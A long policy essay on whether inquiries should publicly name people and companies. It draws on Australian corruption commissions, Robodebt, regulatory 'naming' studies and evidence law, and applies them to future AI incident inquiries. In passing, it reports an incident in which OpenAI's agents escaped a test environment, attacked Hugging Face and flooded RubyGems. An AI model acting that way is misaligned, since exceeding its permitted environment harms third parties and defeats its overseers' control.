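In Queensland the dispute was about whether the state's Crime and Corruption Commission could publish a report at all. In June 2018 the commission received an anonymous complaint about Peter Carne, then the Public Trustee, an official who manages the affairs of people who cannot manage their own. It referred some information to the attorney-general and recommended changes at the trustee's office. It also wrote a report, which made no finding of corrupt conduct, and asked a parliamentary committee to have it tabled, which would make it public. Carne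 sued to prevent this.

Carne won in September 2023, when the High Court of Australia dismissed the Crime and Corruption Commission's appeal (*Crime and Corruption Commission v Carne*, 2023). The judges rejected the commission's argument that parliamentary privilege protected the report from the courts, because the commission had written it for its own purpose of publication and not for the parliamentary committee's business. They also held that no provision of the commission's Act authorised the report. The Crime and Corruption Commission (2023) replied that it and its predecessors had always published reports on the understanding that they had the power to do so.

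The High Court's ruling on Carne also stood in the way of a report concerning Jackie Trad, a former deputy premier. Tim Nicholls, then in opposition, said that under such a rule the public would never have known the details of an Aboriginal man's death in police custody on Palm Island, or of a fraudster who took millions from the state's health department (InDaily Queensland, *High Court ruling on Carne helps Trad, throws spanner into CCC reports*, 2023).

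The state government asked Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, what powers the commission should have. In *The Independent Crime and Corruption Commission Reporting Review*, Holmes (2024) recommended that it ordinarily report on an individual only after a finding of corrupt conduct, such as a finding of guilt, or a sanction based on it. Elected officials would be an exception, but a report on one who had not been found guilty would have to keep to the facts. Under her scheme, the Carne report would probably have stayed private, and a report on someone in Berejiklian's position could have described the grants without calling the conduct corrupt.

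A new government chose a much wider power. Its law, passed on 30 April 2025, lets the commission publish reports and make statements about investigations and complaints at any time, and the Queensland Government (2025) announced that it would also apply retrospectively. The day before the law passed, Dooley (2025), a government member, told Parliament what the report alleged about Carne's personal behaviour. Carne's victory therefore kept the allegations out of the public record for a few years, and they entered it with no official conclusion about whether they amounted to corruption.

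### South Australia and the harm done in secret

South Australia's commission worked mostly in private, but people complained of harm there too. Doug Barr, a senior police officer, took his own life during one of its investigations. The commission had already completed a report clearing him of corruption but released it only after his death, according to AdelaideAZ's *South Australia's ICAC in 2021 stripped of powers to look into misconduct*. His widow, Debbie Barr, wanted to speak to members of parliament about what had happened, but Commissioner Ann Vanstone told her she could not. Frank Pangallo, an upper house member, said this refusal moved him to act, according to InDaily's *ICAC’s refusal to let aggrieved widow speak ‘high catalyst’ for reform* (2021).

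Other witnesses told a parliamentary committee that investigations had ruined their lives and then ended in acquittals or dropped charges. They wanted compensation for lost careers and lasting ill health. The Blayney Chronicle's *Compo for failed SA ICAC cases* reports that the committee recommended a protocol for publishing details when a commission exonerates someone, so that people could recover their reputations sooner.

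Pangallo's reforms, which became law in October 2021, limited the commission's remit to corruption by removing misconduct and maladministration. Vanstone criticised the changes in ICAC South Australia's *An examination of changes effected by recent amendments* (2021). A legislator who had voted for them later told the South Australian Parliament (2024) that doing so had been a mistake. The final bill had appeared shortly before the vote and differed from the version filed weeks earlier.

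Narrowing the commission's remit doesn't address the complaint very well. Barr's family suffered because the commission withheld a clearance, and the change does nothing to make it publish the next one sooner. The narrower remit also excludes the kind of case that matters most for AI, in which someone performed badly without committing a crime.

### Robodebt and the sealed chapter

Robodebt, the Australian government's automated system for finding welfare overpayments, is the closest of these cases to an AI incident, although it used no machine learning. Officials compared the income people had reported each fortnight while on benefits with the annual income in their tax records. Where they had no better figures, the system estimated fortnightly income by dividing the annual total by 26.

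A woman might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then spend the other half on benefits and correctly report no wages. The system would spread the $26,000 on her tax record evenly over the year, as $1,000 a fortnight. She would then appear to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and she would have to disprove the debt, perhaps by finding old payslips.

Between 2016 and 2019, the government recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people, many of whom did not owe it, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*. Felicity de Somerville, a nurse who had just finished maternity leave, found that the welfare agency had taken $11,500 from her bank account even though she had agreed to a payment plan. The recovery scheme was also linked to a number of suicides.

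The Robodebt royal commission reported in July 2023. It was led by Holmes, who wrote the Queensland review the following year, and she called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The cause was easy to find, since anyone could check the method of averaging annual income across 26 fortnights. It was harder to establish who had known that the method was unlawful and whom they had misled. The public record of the Hugging Face attack is similarly incomplete on what OpenAI's managers knew.

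The published volumes criticised ministers and senior officials by name, among them Scott Morrison, a former prime minister who had been social services minister when the scheme began. Holmes put her referrals to other bodies in a separate chapter and recommended that it stay sealed so as not to prejudice any future civil action or prosecution. The ministers Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek explained this in *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report* when they decided to release the chapter. The referrals went to the federal police, the agency that governs the public service, and the heads of departments, among others. Holmes referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), the federal counterpart of NSW ICAC.

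The NACC at first declined to investigate, saying the royal commission had fully aired the issues. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that hundreds of people then complained, and that the inspector who oversees the NACC found the decision flawed because the NACC's commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. In December 2024 Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, took over deciding what to do with the referrals. He concluded that each raised a corruption issue and that an investigation was in the public interest. A deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, began the investigation in April 2025, and the commissioner took no part.

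Kilgour's team took evidence from more than 40 witnesses and held its hearings in private. On 11 March 2026 the NACC named all six people and published the evidence for its conclusion about each. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct:

- Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials of another department in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet.
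- Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of that other department, the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. Monash Lens adds that she had concealed legal advice that the scheme was unlawful.

The NACC cleared Morrison, Kathryn Campbell, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino. It accepted that Morrison was entitled to rely on his department's advice. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, and a criminal court could not hear their key admissions. The next day the government released the sealed chapter.

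Holmes sealed the chapter to protect possible trials, and she could not have known in 2023 that there would be none. Those who benefited most from the secrecy were probably the four people the NACC cleared. According to Canberra Daily, the chapter referred Morrison for knowingly allowing Cabinet to be misled. If Holmes had published the referral at once, he would have spent 32 months under official suspicion of corruption before the NACC, using much of the same evidence, rejected the allegation. Instead, the public learned of the referral and the clearance within a day or so of each other.

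This protection harmed other people. Holmes had openly criticised a number of officials, and until March 2026 any of them might have been one of the six. People who objected to the NACC's refusal had no official way of knowing whom it had declined to investigate. The victims could not tell whether anything was happening while they waited.

The chapter stayed sealed for about 32 months, and most of that time had little to do with protecting a trial. It took 21 months for the NACC to start investigating, and the investigation took the other 11. Holmes had tied publication to other bodies' work without setting a date, and the NACC at first refused to investigate. A time limit that a judge could extend would have kept most of the benefit of sealing the chapter and perhaps cut the wait by more than half.

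The NACC took the royal commission's thoroughness as a reason to do nothing, and it changed course only after complaints and an inspector's report. This runs against an assumption that supporters of naming tend to make, that a public finding puts pressure on other authorities to act.

The March 2026 report by the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) did little except name people. No charges followed, both officials found corrupt had already retired, and the NACC made no recommendations because the government had carried out the relevant ones from 2023. De Somerville told reporters that the lack of consequences was "grossly disappointing but not surprising". Greens senator Penny Allman-Payne, quoted in The Point, complained that two staff had been found corrupt while the scheme's "architects" were "still sitting pretty". According to the commission's *NACC publishes investigation report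 into Robodebt referrals* (2026), it published the report so that people could see how it had reached each conclusion. Showing that reasoning matters at least as much for the four people it cleared as for the two it found corrupt.

### NuCoal's shareholders

Findings can also harm people who were not investigated. NuCoal Resources, a listed company with some 3,000 shareholders, held a licence to explore for coal at Doyles Creek in New South Wales. In August 2013 ICAC concluded that corrupt conduct had affected the grant of the licence to its original holder. In January 2014 the state's parliament passed an Act cancelling the licence without compensation. The shareholders lost the company's main asset because of how a minister and others had behaved before NuCoal was listed.

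Newcastle Herald's *No joy for NuCoal innocents* gives the share price at each stage:

| Date | Event | Share price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2011 | Peak | 62 cents |
| October 2011 | ICAC's inquiry announced | 35 cents |
| August 2013 | ICAC publishes its findings | 7–8 cents |
| January 2014 | Parliament cancels the licence | 2 cents |

The shares had already lost nearly nine-tenths of their peak value by the time parliament acted. They fell from 35 cents to 7 or 8 between the announcement of the inquiry and ICAC's findings. Other influences, such as the coal market, may account for part of that fall, and investors probably also expected the state to take the licence away, so the figures can't isolate the effect of the finding. They do suggest that most of the damage to a company can come before an inquiry reports.

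A later parliamentary inquiry refused to treat the company's directors as innocent parties because it held that they knew, or should have known, of the public controversy over the licence before they invested. That reasoning is weaker for a small shareholder who bought on the stock exchange in 2011. In June 2025, 50 investors were still asking the prime minister to help them win compensation for alleged losses of $400 million, according to The Australian Financial Review's *PM urged to deal with Trump on coal investor compensation*.

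The criminal case ended differently from ICAC's inquiry. The former minister who had granted the licence and the former chairman of its original holder were convicted in 2017. They won an appeal and were acquitted at a retrial in 2022, but the licence stayed cancelled.

### The argument over findings without charges

Defenders of such findings argue that criminal law covers only a small part of what the public may expect of officials. Berejiklian's relationship was lawful, and ministers routinely approve grants, but voters had good reason to want to know that she had supported spending in her secret partner's electorate. They would not have learned this from a system that published only convictions. Megan Latham, then ICAC's commissioner, argued in SBS's *ICAC hearings must be public* that public hearings also let people judge whether ICAC treats witnesses fairly.

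Kirk points out that anyone may investigate a matter and give an opinion. People take a commission's opinion more seriously than a private citizen's because the commission can compel evidence, has to be fair, usually has respected leaders and gives its reasons in writing.

Critics object to the weight these findings carry. The Rule of Law Education Centre's *Part II*, one of a series of critical essays on ICAC, argues that nobody can test the merits of a finding and that a person ICAC has wrongly called corrupt has no way to restore their innocence. Berejiklian, for instance, could not ask the judges to decide for themselves whether she had been corrupt. Most readers also do not know the two tests in the Act, so "serious corrupt conduct" sounds to them like a crime, and a worse one than many that people are jailed for.

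The reformers disagree about remedies. South Australia's committee wanted a procedure for publishing exonerations. Holmes thought Queensland needed neither stronger review nor a protocol for repairing reputations, and preferred to limit what the commission could publish. An inspector can help with some errors, as the reversal of the NACC's refusal showed, but inspectors mostly deal with a commission's conduct.

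The defenders have the stronger case for publishing facts, but the critics are more persuasive about the label "corrupt". A report on Berejiklian could have set out the relationship, the grants and her duty to disclose, and concluded that she had broken the ministerial code. Readers would have learned as much, and she would not have been labelled with a word that most people associate with bribery. Reports still need conclusions, because a list of allegations with no finding, as in the Carne report, encourages readers to assume the worst and gives the person nothing specific to rebut.

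### From officials to companies

Officials hold power that the public has lent them, and citizens who dislike how a welfare department works can't switch to another. That is largely why officials are judged by a standard as loose as "breach of public trust". A private AI developer has accepted no such trust, so an inquiry would need a firmer standard to fault one, such as the company's own safety policy or a published technical standard. The argument changes when a developer sells a system that does the government's work. If a private firm had built Robodebt and hidden legal advice about it, the public would have had much the same claim to know.

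The personal harm only partly carries over to companies. A company has no family or health to lose, so the worst consequences in South Australia have no corporate equivalent. But its employees can suffer that harm, and a finding against a company can easily turn into one against the three or four people who ran the project. An inquiry can limit this by criticising the organisation for a decision and naming an individual only when that person's own conduct requires it, as with the officials who misled others over Robodebt. Harm to outsiders is a bigger problem with companies than it was with Greiner, because companies have shareholders.

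Compulsory questioning works better against companies than against individuals. Forcing a person to testify may make it harder to prosecute them later, as it did with Withnell and Wilson. In Australia and the United States a company has no privilege against self-incrimination, so investigators can usually demand its emails and test records and still use them against it. Someone investigating who approved OpenAI's restart could start with the documents and then decide whose testimony was worth the risk to a later prosecution.

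The Carne ruling applies to any official AI inquiry. The Queensland commission had published for years on a mistaken assumption about its powers. A legislature that creates an AI incident board should state expressly whether the board may publish criticism of a named company, including when it finds no breach. As Kirk notes, private reviewers need nobody's permission to publish, but they can't compel evidence and the people they criticise can sue them for defamation. METR and Redwood would have been in that position if they had gone on to blame OpenAI.

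Sealing a referral to prosecutors is harder to justify for a company than for a person. Only a few firms build the most advanced models, so if an inquiry announced that it had referred an unnamed developer, suspicion would fall on all of them, and a listed company might have to tell its investors about the referral anyway. An inquiry could publish its findings about the company immediately and seal only the referrals of individual employees until a set date.

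## Whether being named changes how companies behave

An inquiry cannot fine anyone, so its report can deter a company only through how others respond to it. Customers may cancel contracts or demand guarantees. Investors may sell their shares or charge more for a loan, and engineers may leave for a competitor. Politicians may act too, as the New South Wales parliament did when it cancelled NuCoal's coal licence after ICAC's findings. Rivals may also read the report and fix the same weakness in their own systems, even if the named company loses nothing.

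Economists use the term "reputational penalty" for what a company loses, beyond fines and damages, because others trust it less. Single cases are weak evidence of whether the prospect of such a penalty changes conduct. Microsoft, for example, began its security overhaul before the report that criticised it came out. Better evidence comes from researchers who compared companies named by the authorities with similar companies that were not, or who measured how much further a company's share price fell than its fine would explain.

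### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers that broke its rules. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, it did this for violations that led to a fine of at least $40,000, and sent the releases to local media and trade publications.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used that threshold as a natural experiment. A factory that OSHA fined $41,000 is probably much like one that it fined $39,000, but normally only the one with the larger fine would appear in a press release. If factories near the publicised one then break fewer rules than factories near the other, publicity is the likely reason, because the two fines were almost the same.

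After an OSHA press release, other workplaces improved their compliance substantially and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same effect. The trade magazine JLC put the improvement in compliance at 73%.

Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers, such as quitting or asking for more pay after reading about a dangerous plant nearby. The American Economic Association noted that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect. Johnson suggested that social media might partly replace them, and mentioned Google workers who already use it to publicise what their employer does.

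This study gives the strongest support for naming because Johnson measured conduct and injuries rather than share prices. The result may not fully apply to AI, though. OSHA's press releases described breaches of written rules, so a nearby employer could check whether it was breaking the same ones. A report that an AI developer "released the update without running its dosing tests" would be similarly useful to rivals, but criticism of its "poor safety culture" would give them much less to act on.

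The workers in Johnson's study also had a personal reason to care, because they could be injured next. An AI company's systems rarely hurt its own engineers. The engineers may have more bargaining power than factory workers because they are harder to replace, but nobody has shown that they would use it on behalf of strangers.

### Customers, investors and outsiders

Share prices give a rough measure of what publicity costs a company, but news about misconduct tends to come out in pieces over several years, as a rumour, an investigation, a charge, a settlement and then a lawsuit. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided that problem by studying Britain between 2001 and early 2011. In that period the Financial Services Authority (FSA) and the London Stock Exchange normally said nothing about an investigation until it was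 over, then announced the misconduct, the fine and any compensation on the same day.

The three economists started with 341 announcements and kept only those about listed companies or their subsidiaries. They then dropped cases in which the news had leaked or something else might have moved the price, which left 40. For each one, they measured the change in share price from the day before the announcement to the day after, and compared it with the change predicted from the movement of the whole market. If a share usually moves in line with the market, and it falls 2% while the market rises 1%, the unexplained loss is 3%.

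On average the companies lost 1.68% of their value, while the fines and compensation came to only 0.27%. The remaining 1.41% is the estimated reputational penalty. It is about nine times the average fine, or about five times the fine and compensation together. The average hides a sharp division between two kinds of victim:

| Average, as a share of the company's value | Customers or investors harmed (26 cases) | Outsiders harmed (14 cases) |
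| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in share price | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | None |
| Change left after subtracting both payments | −2.31% | +0.43% |

The small rise in the right-hand column is not statistically significant, so the best reading is that investors did not react. The fines in these cases were if anything larger, so the lack of reaction was not due to regulators treating the cases as trivial.

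Typical cases in the left-hand column were a bank that sold people unsuitable mortgages and a company that delayed telling its shareholders bad news. Most cases in the right-hand column were failures to check for money laundering or to report share trades. A saver who learns that a bank has mis-sold mortgages has a reason to move her money, but a bank's failure to check for money laundering doesn't make her savings less safe.

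Fourteen cases are too few to prove much, but research on pollution points the same way. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters lost about as much market value as they faced in legal penalties, which leaves little room for a reputational penalty. The study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, with known fines for 148 of them, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis, confirmed the result, and found no significant reputational penalty in more recent data either.

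Fraud against investors produces the opposite result. In 2008 Jonathan Karpoff, who also led the pollution study, published a study with Scott Lee and Gerald Martin of 585 American companies that the securities regulator had pursued for misstating their accounts. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the researchers estimated the reputational penalty at more than seven times as much.

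All of these cases concerned regulators or prosecutors who could punish the company, so investors might react less to an inquiry's report. The British cases are still a fairly close parallel, because the FSA sent each company a warning notice with its reasons, considered the reply and then published its conclusions. But the company usually agreed to a settlement, so investors had little doubt that the conclusions were right. They might be less sure of an inquiry's finding if the company rejected it.

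### When an AI system harms outsiders

Many of the people AI systems hurt have no dealings with the developer. Elaine Herzberg was crossing the road when Uber's test car hit her. When OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems with packages and took over a German wiki, the people affected may not have been OpenAI's customers. The 53 people whose images leaked from ChatGPT, however, were its users. Hugging Face supplied a service to OpenAI, but OpenAI could probably manage without its goodwill.

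Applying the British percentages to the invented hospital case shows how much the difference could matter. Suppose the developer is worth £10 billion, the dosing tests would cost £2 million, and skipping them creates a 1% chance of a disaster that leads to a published finding.

- If customers are the victims, the finding costs the developer 2.31% of its value, or £231 million. One per cent of that is £2.31 million, so it is slightly cheaper to run the tests.
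- If outsiders are the victims, the reputational penalty is about zero, and the developer saves £2 million by skipping them.

The developer's customers were the hospitals, not the patients who received double doses. But the hospitals would face the lawsuits and the grieving families, which would give them strong reason to leave the developer, so its loss would probably be close to the higher one.

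Customers may also care about harm to strangers when it shows something about the product they are buying. A bank's failure to report share trades does not mean it will lose its customers' deposits, but an agent that breaks out of a test environment and attacks another company might well do something similar inside a customer's network. So the zero loss in the British data probably understates what a developer would lose after an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

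It seems a better guide when the fault lies in how the developer treats people who aren't its customers. If a developer ignored repeated warnings that criminals were using its model to defraud pensioners, the model would still work as well as ever for the law firms and software companies that pay for it, and they would have little commercial reason to switch.

In a VoxEU column on their study, Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded that penalties should be "much greater" when the victims are outsiders, because the market will not impose a penalty of its own. An inquiry cannot impose penalties, but it can establish facts that help a regulator impose one or a legislature create one. Publicity alone is a weak deterrent when the victims are outsiders.

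### Naming a company before the investigation ends

OSHA and the FSA named companies after investigating them. In February 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which in 2013 took over the FSA's supervision of how financial firms behave, proposed announcing investigations into named firms whenever it judged that doing so would be in the public interest. Its existing policy was to announce them only in exceptional circumstances.

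The FCA argued that early publicity would reassure the public that it was acting, encourage witnesses to come forward and show other firms what it was worried about. Firms and their trade associations replied that an announcement could drive away customers and investors even if the regulator later dropped the case, as it often did. They also objected that a firm might get only a day's notice before an announcement. Jeremy Hunt, then the chancellor, urged the FCA to reconsider.

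In November 2024 the FCA offered ten working days' notice and said it would consider the effect on the firm. A House of Lords committee still criticised the plan in a February 2025 report, and in March the FCA abandoned the new test, citing a lack of consensus. It kept some narrower changes, such as confirming investigations that others had already made public and warning consumers about suspected wrongdoing by firms it did not regulate.

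The dispute was mostly about fairness, but early naming may also deter less than its supporters expect. Suppose an authority opens ten investigations and later drops six. If it names all ten companies at the start, investors know that each is more likely than not to be cleared, so they react less strongly than they would to a proven case. The six innocent companies still lose market value, and the four guilty ones lose less that day than they would have after a finding. The rest of their loss may come later, when it is harder to separate from the effects of other news.

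Rivals also learn little from an early announcement such as "We are investigating this company's AI agent," because they cannot tell from it which test to run. The employers in Johnson's study, by contrast, had a list of violations to learn from.

Early disclosure is much easier to justify when other people are in danger. If investigators in the hospital case find in the first week that one version of the agent doubles doses, every hospital using it needs to know that day. A notice naming the product and describing the error would almost certainly hurt the developer's share price, but its purpose is to prevent more overdoses, and hospitals need it whoever turns out to be at fault.

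The FCA's decision matters less for an incident that is already public. OpenAI identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face attack before any official body could. Announcing an inquiry would have given investors, customers and politicians an official reason for suspicion, but they already knew of OpenAI's role.

### How investors have reacted to AI incidents

Few researchers have measured how share prices respond to AI failures. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the companies' value fell. Small companies lost more than large ones, which fits the British finding that reputational penalties take a smaller share of a big company's value. Recent failures also reduced value more than earlier ones.

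Song and colleagues found that companies lost the most after inaccurate results, followed by safety failures, privacy breaches and unfair treatment. This order roughly fits the research on outsiders. Customers suffer directly when a service gives them wrong answers, whereas the victims of unfairness are often people such as job applicants, who did not buy the system and cannot cancel it. Safety failures fit less neatly because they can hurt either customers or passers-by.

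*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a far larger figure, an average short-term loss of 21.04%. It covers only five American companies, so one disastrous case could account for much of the average. Neither study separates companies that an official body found at fault from those that only had a failure, so neither shows how much a finding of fault would add to the loss.

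Companies seldom treat AI incidents as something investors need to know about. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, to 21 companies listed in the United States. They then searched the reports each company filed with the securities regulator in the 12 months after an incident.

Only four of the 307 incidents were identifiable in those filings. For three more, the company mentioned a lawsuit or another legal consequence without clearly describing the incident. For 278, the filings contained only general language about that type of technology or harm, and for 22 the researchers found nothing relevant. To check their keyword searches, they read every relevant filing in full for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found no further disclosures.

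The companies did not necessarily break the law. They have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and no American rule specifically required listed companies to report AI incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla also did not search press releases or calls with investors. They rated 215 of the 307 incidents as limited in severity. Two of the 42 they rated severe appeared in filings in substantive form, but seven disclosures in total are too few to show whether severity affects disclosure.

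The low number could mean that companies are hiding bad news, or that the incidents did not matter to their finances. The second explanation must account for much of it, since investors evidently react little to most AI incidents. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 86 of the incidents and Meta had 81. If each of Alphabet's had cost it 2% of its value, the company would have lost more than four-fifths of its value relative to the market (0.98^86 ≈ 0.18).

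The incidents that did reach company filings tended to have cost money or led to legal action. The property company Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its self-driving unit, Cruise. Cruise is an exception to the pattern in the financial cases because the victim was an outsider. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco, and California suspended its permits. The state's intervention was enough to make the harm expensive, without a loss of customers.

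Disclosure differed between developers and companies that ran their own systems. In 49 of the incidents, the listed company had built the system but somebody else had used it, and no filing discussed any of these incidents in substance. An inquiry that named the developer in such a case might therefore tell investors something they would not have learned from the company. Investors might not care, though, because most of the incidents in the database had already been in the news.

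### Private companies and few suppliers

The securities study excluded 243 incidents because the companies involved were private, as OpenAI and Anthropic were when the researchers collected their data. Private companies also have investors, but they cannot respond to a report by selling shares on an exchange, and outsiders rarely learn what they think. OpenAI had no public share price that could fall when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It had filed confidentially for a share offering the month before, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for* (2026).

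Some large AI developers are quickly becoming publicly traded companies. SpaceX, one of the six companies in the White House agreement on safety teams and auditors, went public in June and raised $75 billion. Anthropic's shares are due to begin trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026), after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*, 2026). Anthropic will now have to file regular reports with the securities regulator, and an official finding against it could move its share price within minutes.

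A stock market listing gives more people a reason to read an inquiry's report, but it doesn't change who can punish the company. Shareholders sell when they expect profits to fall, and they have little reason to expect that if the victims are outsiders and no regulator or court is likely to act. A developer about to sell shares to the public for the first time may be more sensitive to criticism than one already listed, because an unfavorable report could lower the share price or delay the sale.

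Customers are also less likely to respond when they have few alternatives. A hospital that learns its developer skipped the dosing tests will leave only if it thinks another developer is more careful, and only a few companies build the most advanced models. The hospital may also have spent a year connecting the agent to its records. Because an inquiry usually examines one company, its report won't show whether the others run the tests, and the hospital may reasonably conclude that the company that was just investigated is now the safest choice. Customers could punish the developer more effectively if the inquiry compared it with its competitors, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did with Microsoft.

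Large buyers have more influence than the market as a whole. A government department that buys AI for several hundred thousand staff can make proof of testing a condition of the next contract without changing supplier. It can do this even if the people harmed were not its staff, since a government answers to the public too. The inquiry's report would give its officials a reason for the demand and describe the tests to ask for.

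Publicly naming one AI developer may warn its rivals more easily because there are few leading developers. OSHA had to rely on local newspapers to reach thousands of employers, most of whom had never heard of the company it had fined, whereas every leading AI developer would read a report on one of the others. Whether they acted on it would depend partly on cost. Employers near a publicised factory could improve their compliance without falling behind a competitor on the other side of the country, but an AI developer that adds two weeks of testing to each release may lose customers to one that doesn't. A finding that a developer lacked a precaution is more likely to change the whole industry if a regulator or the major buyers then require that precaution of every developer.

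## What courts do with an inquiry's findings

Victims' lawyers read an inquiry's report, as do regulators and large buyers, and it may determine whether the victims sue. The report can make their case much easier to win, and countries differ on how much use of it they allow.

In the hospital case, the families' lawyers would want three things from the inquiry:

- the report, which concludes that the developer released the update without its dosing tests;
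- the testimony of an engineer who said that a manager had cancelled the tests;
- the emails and test logs that the inquiry collected from the developer.

A law can keep any one of these out of court and let in the others.

### The report in a damages case

The U.S. Code bars litigants from putting any part of an NTSB accident report into evidence, or otherwise using it, in a suit for damages over something the report mentions. The board reads this narrowly, applying the ban to the report in which it states the probable cause while its regulations allow litigants to use its investigators' factual reports. A newsletter by the law firm Alan Armstrong Law contrasts those regulations with the statute, which it calls explicit and unambiguous.

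Courts have not settled how much of an investigation report is admissible. CSH Law's *What information from an NTSB report is admissible evidence in court* advises that judges will admit the factual portions at most, and never the probable cause. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a stricter ruling by a federal court in Washington State, in a case against a helicopter parts company. The judge excluded the board's report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, although one side argued that factual information from an investigation was admissible. A claimant's expert is therefore safer working from the raw data.

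Companies value this protection. After a United Airlines jet crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, the claimants wanted to show the jury the board's report to support their claims, including one for punitive damages. United and General Electric, which had made the engines, asked the judge to exclude any reference to the report (*In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa*, 1991).

Congress wrote a slightly different bar for the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidental releases from industrial plants. The statute, set out in the board's *Legislative Authority*, keeps its "conclusions, findings, or recommendations" out of damages suits. It also stops courts from reviewing the board's reports. A chemical company therefore cannot ask a judge to overturn a report it thinks is wrong, but claimants cannot use the report's conclusions to win damages from the company. The records the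 board collects are public unless a company can show that releasing them would seriously harm its competitive position. The board also restricts expert testimony by its staff, because their opinions may reveal the board's, according to its rule on FindLaw (2025).

These bars are exceptions to the ordinary American rules of evidence, which let a civil court admit factual findings from an official investigation unless there is reason to distrust them. In *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey* (1988), the Supreme Court held that such findings can include the investigators' opinions and conclusions. So if Congress created an AI incident board and said nothing about lawsuits, victims could probably put its findings before a jury. Judges would still have some discretion. The judge in the Deepwater Horizon oil spill litigation kept the investigation materials out of the trial altogether.

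English courts can admit official air accident reports as evidence. Orlando Rogers died in a crash while flying as a passenger with the pilot Scott Hoyle, and Rogers's family sued Hoyle for negligence, relying on the official investigators' report. Hoyle asked the court to exclude it. The High Court refused in *Rogers v Hoyle* (2013), and the Court of Appeal agreed in March 2014. According to HFW's *Landmark English Court of Appeal decision* (2014), the Department for Transport and the airlines' trade association, IATA, argued that admitting the report would damage future investigations, but the judges were not persuaded.

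Hoyle's best argument was the rule from the 1943 case *Hollington v Hewthorn* that one court's findings are not evidence in a later civil case. The Court of Appeal held that the rule does not cover expert opinion. Sheehan (2014), in *Expert Evidence Alerter*, explains that the report's statements of fact were also admissible, but its opinions on matters that require no expertise were not. The trial judge should normally read the whole report and disregard those opinions, which saves the lawyers from arguing over every paragraph.

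Under the English approach, a technical report that blames nobody may give claimants better evidence than one that condemns the company. In the hospital case, a judge could rely on the inquiry's explanation that the agent counted the evening dose twice, because working that out takes expertise. The judge would probably have to ignore the finding that managers knew nobody had run the tests, since a judge can read the emails and decide that without help. The same reasoning would probably exclude much of what the Grenfell panel wrote about the manufacturers' dishonesty.

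Admitting the report can also put the defendant at a disadvantage. The law firm CMS notes that the information behind the air investigators' opinions has been difficult to obtain, and a pilot can't easily rebut an opinion without that information.

European Union law on air accidents protects the material behind the final report, including witness statements, investigators' notes, drafts and cockpit voice recordings, but does not expressly bar the report itself from court. A court may order disclosure of the protected material if the benefits outweigh the harm to that investigation and future ones, but it may release only what is strictly necessary. The report must keep individuals anonymous, and a safety recommendation can never create a presumption of blame. If a similar rule covered AI, a recommendation that a developer test every update would not by itself count against the developer.

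### What witnesses said and what companies wrote

Like NSW ICAC, an Australian royal commission can make witnesses answer questions even if the answers incriminate them, unless they already face charges over the same matter. Under the *Royal Commissions Act 1902* (2026), a witness who refuses to answer a relevant question faces up to two years in prison. But no court may use a witness's testimony against them in a civil or criminal case, except in a prosecution under the Act itself, for example for lying to the commission.

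The protection covers only a "natural person", meaning a human being. If the hospital developer's engineer tells a royal commission that a manager cancelled the dosing tests, the families cannot use that statement against the engineer. Nothing in this part of the Act stops them from using it against the company, though other rules of evidence, such as those on hearsay, might.

A regulator may be able to use testimony that can't be used in court. In *X v Australian Prudential Regulation Authority*, the High Court of Australia considered whether a financial regulator could use what a witness had told the royal commission on the collapse of the insurer HIH. It held that this depended on a different section of the Act, which forbids punishing people for giving evidence.

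The Act also exempts witnesses from revealing a "secret process of manufacture". Its drafters were not thinking of AI, but a developer might argue that the phrase covers how it trains its models.

British witnesses can refuse to incriminate themselves, so the Grenfell inquiry needed a promise from the Attorney General before some of them would talk. The Attorney General's Office's *Factsheet on the Attorney General's undertaking to The Grenfell Tower Inquiry* explains that prosecutors could not use individuals' oral evidence against them. Local Government Lawyer's *Attorney General gives undertaking to Grenfell Tower Inquiry on oral evidence* adds that prosecutors could not use it to decide whether to charge them. The promise left out companies, none of which had asked for it. After some companies said they would refuse to answer questions, the Attorney General extended the promise to companies,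 according to the *Factsheet on the extension to Attorney General's undertaking*.

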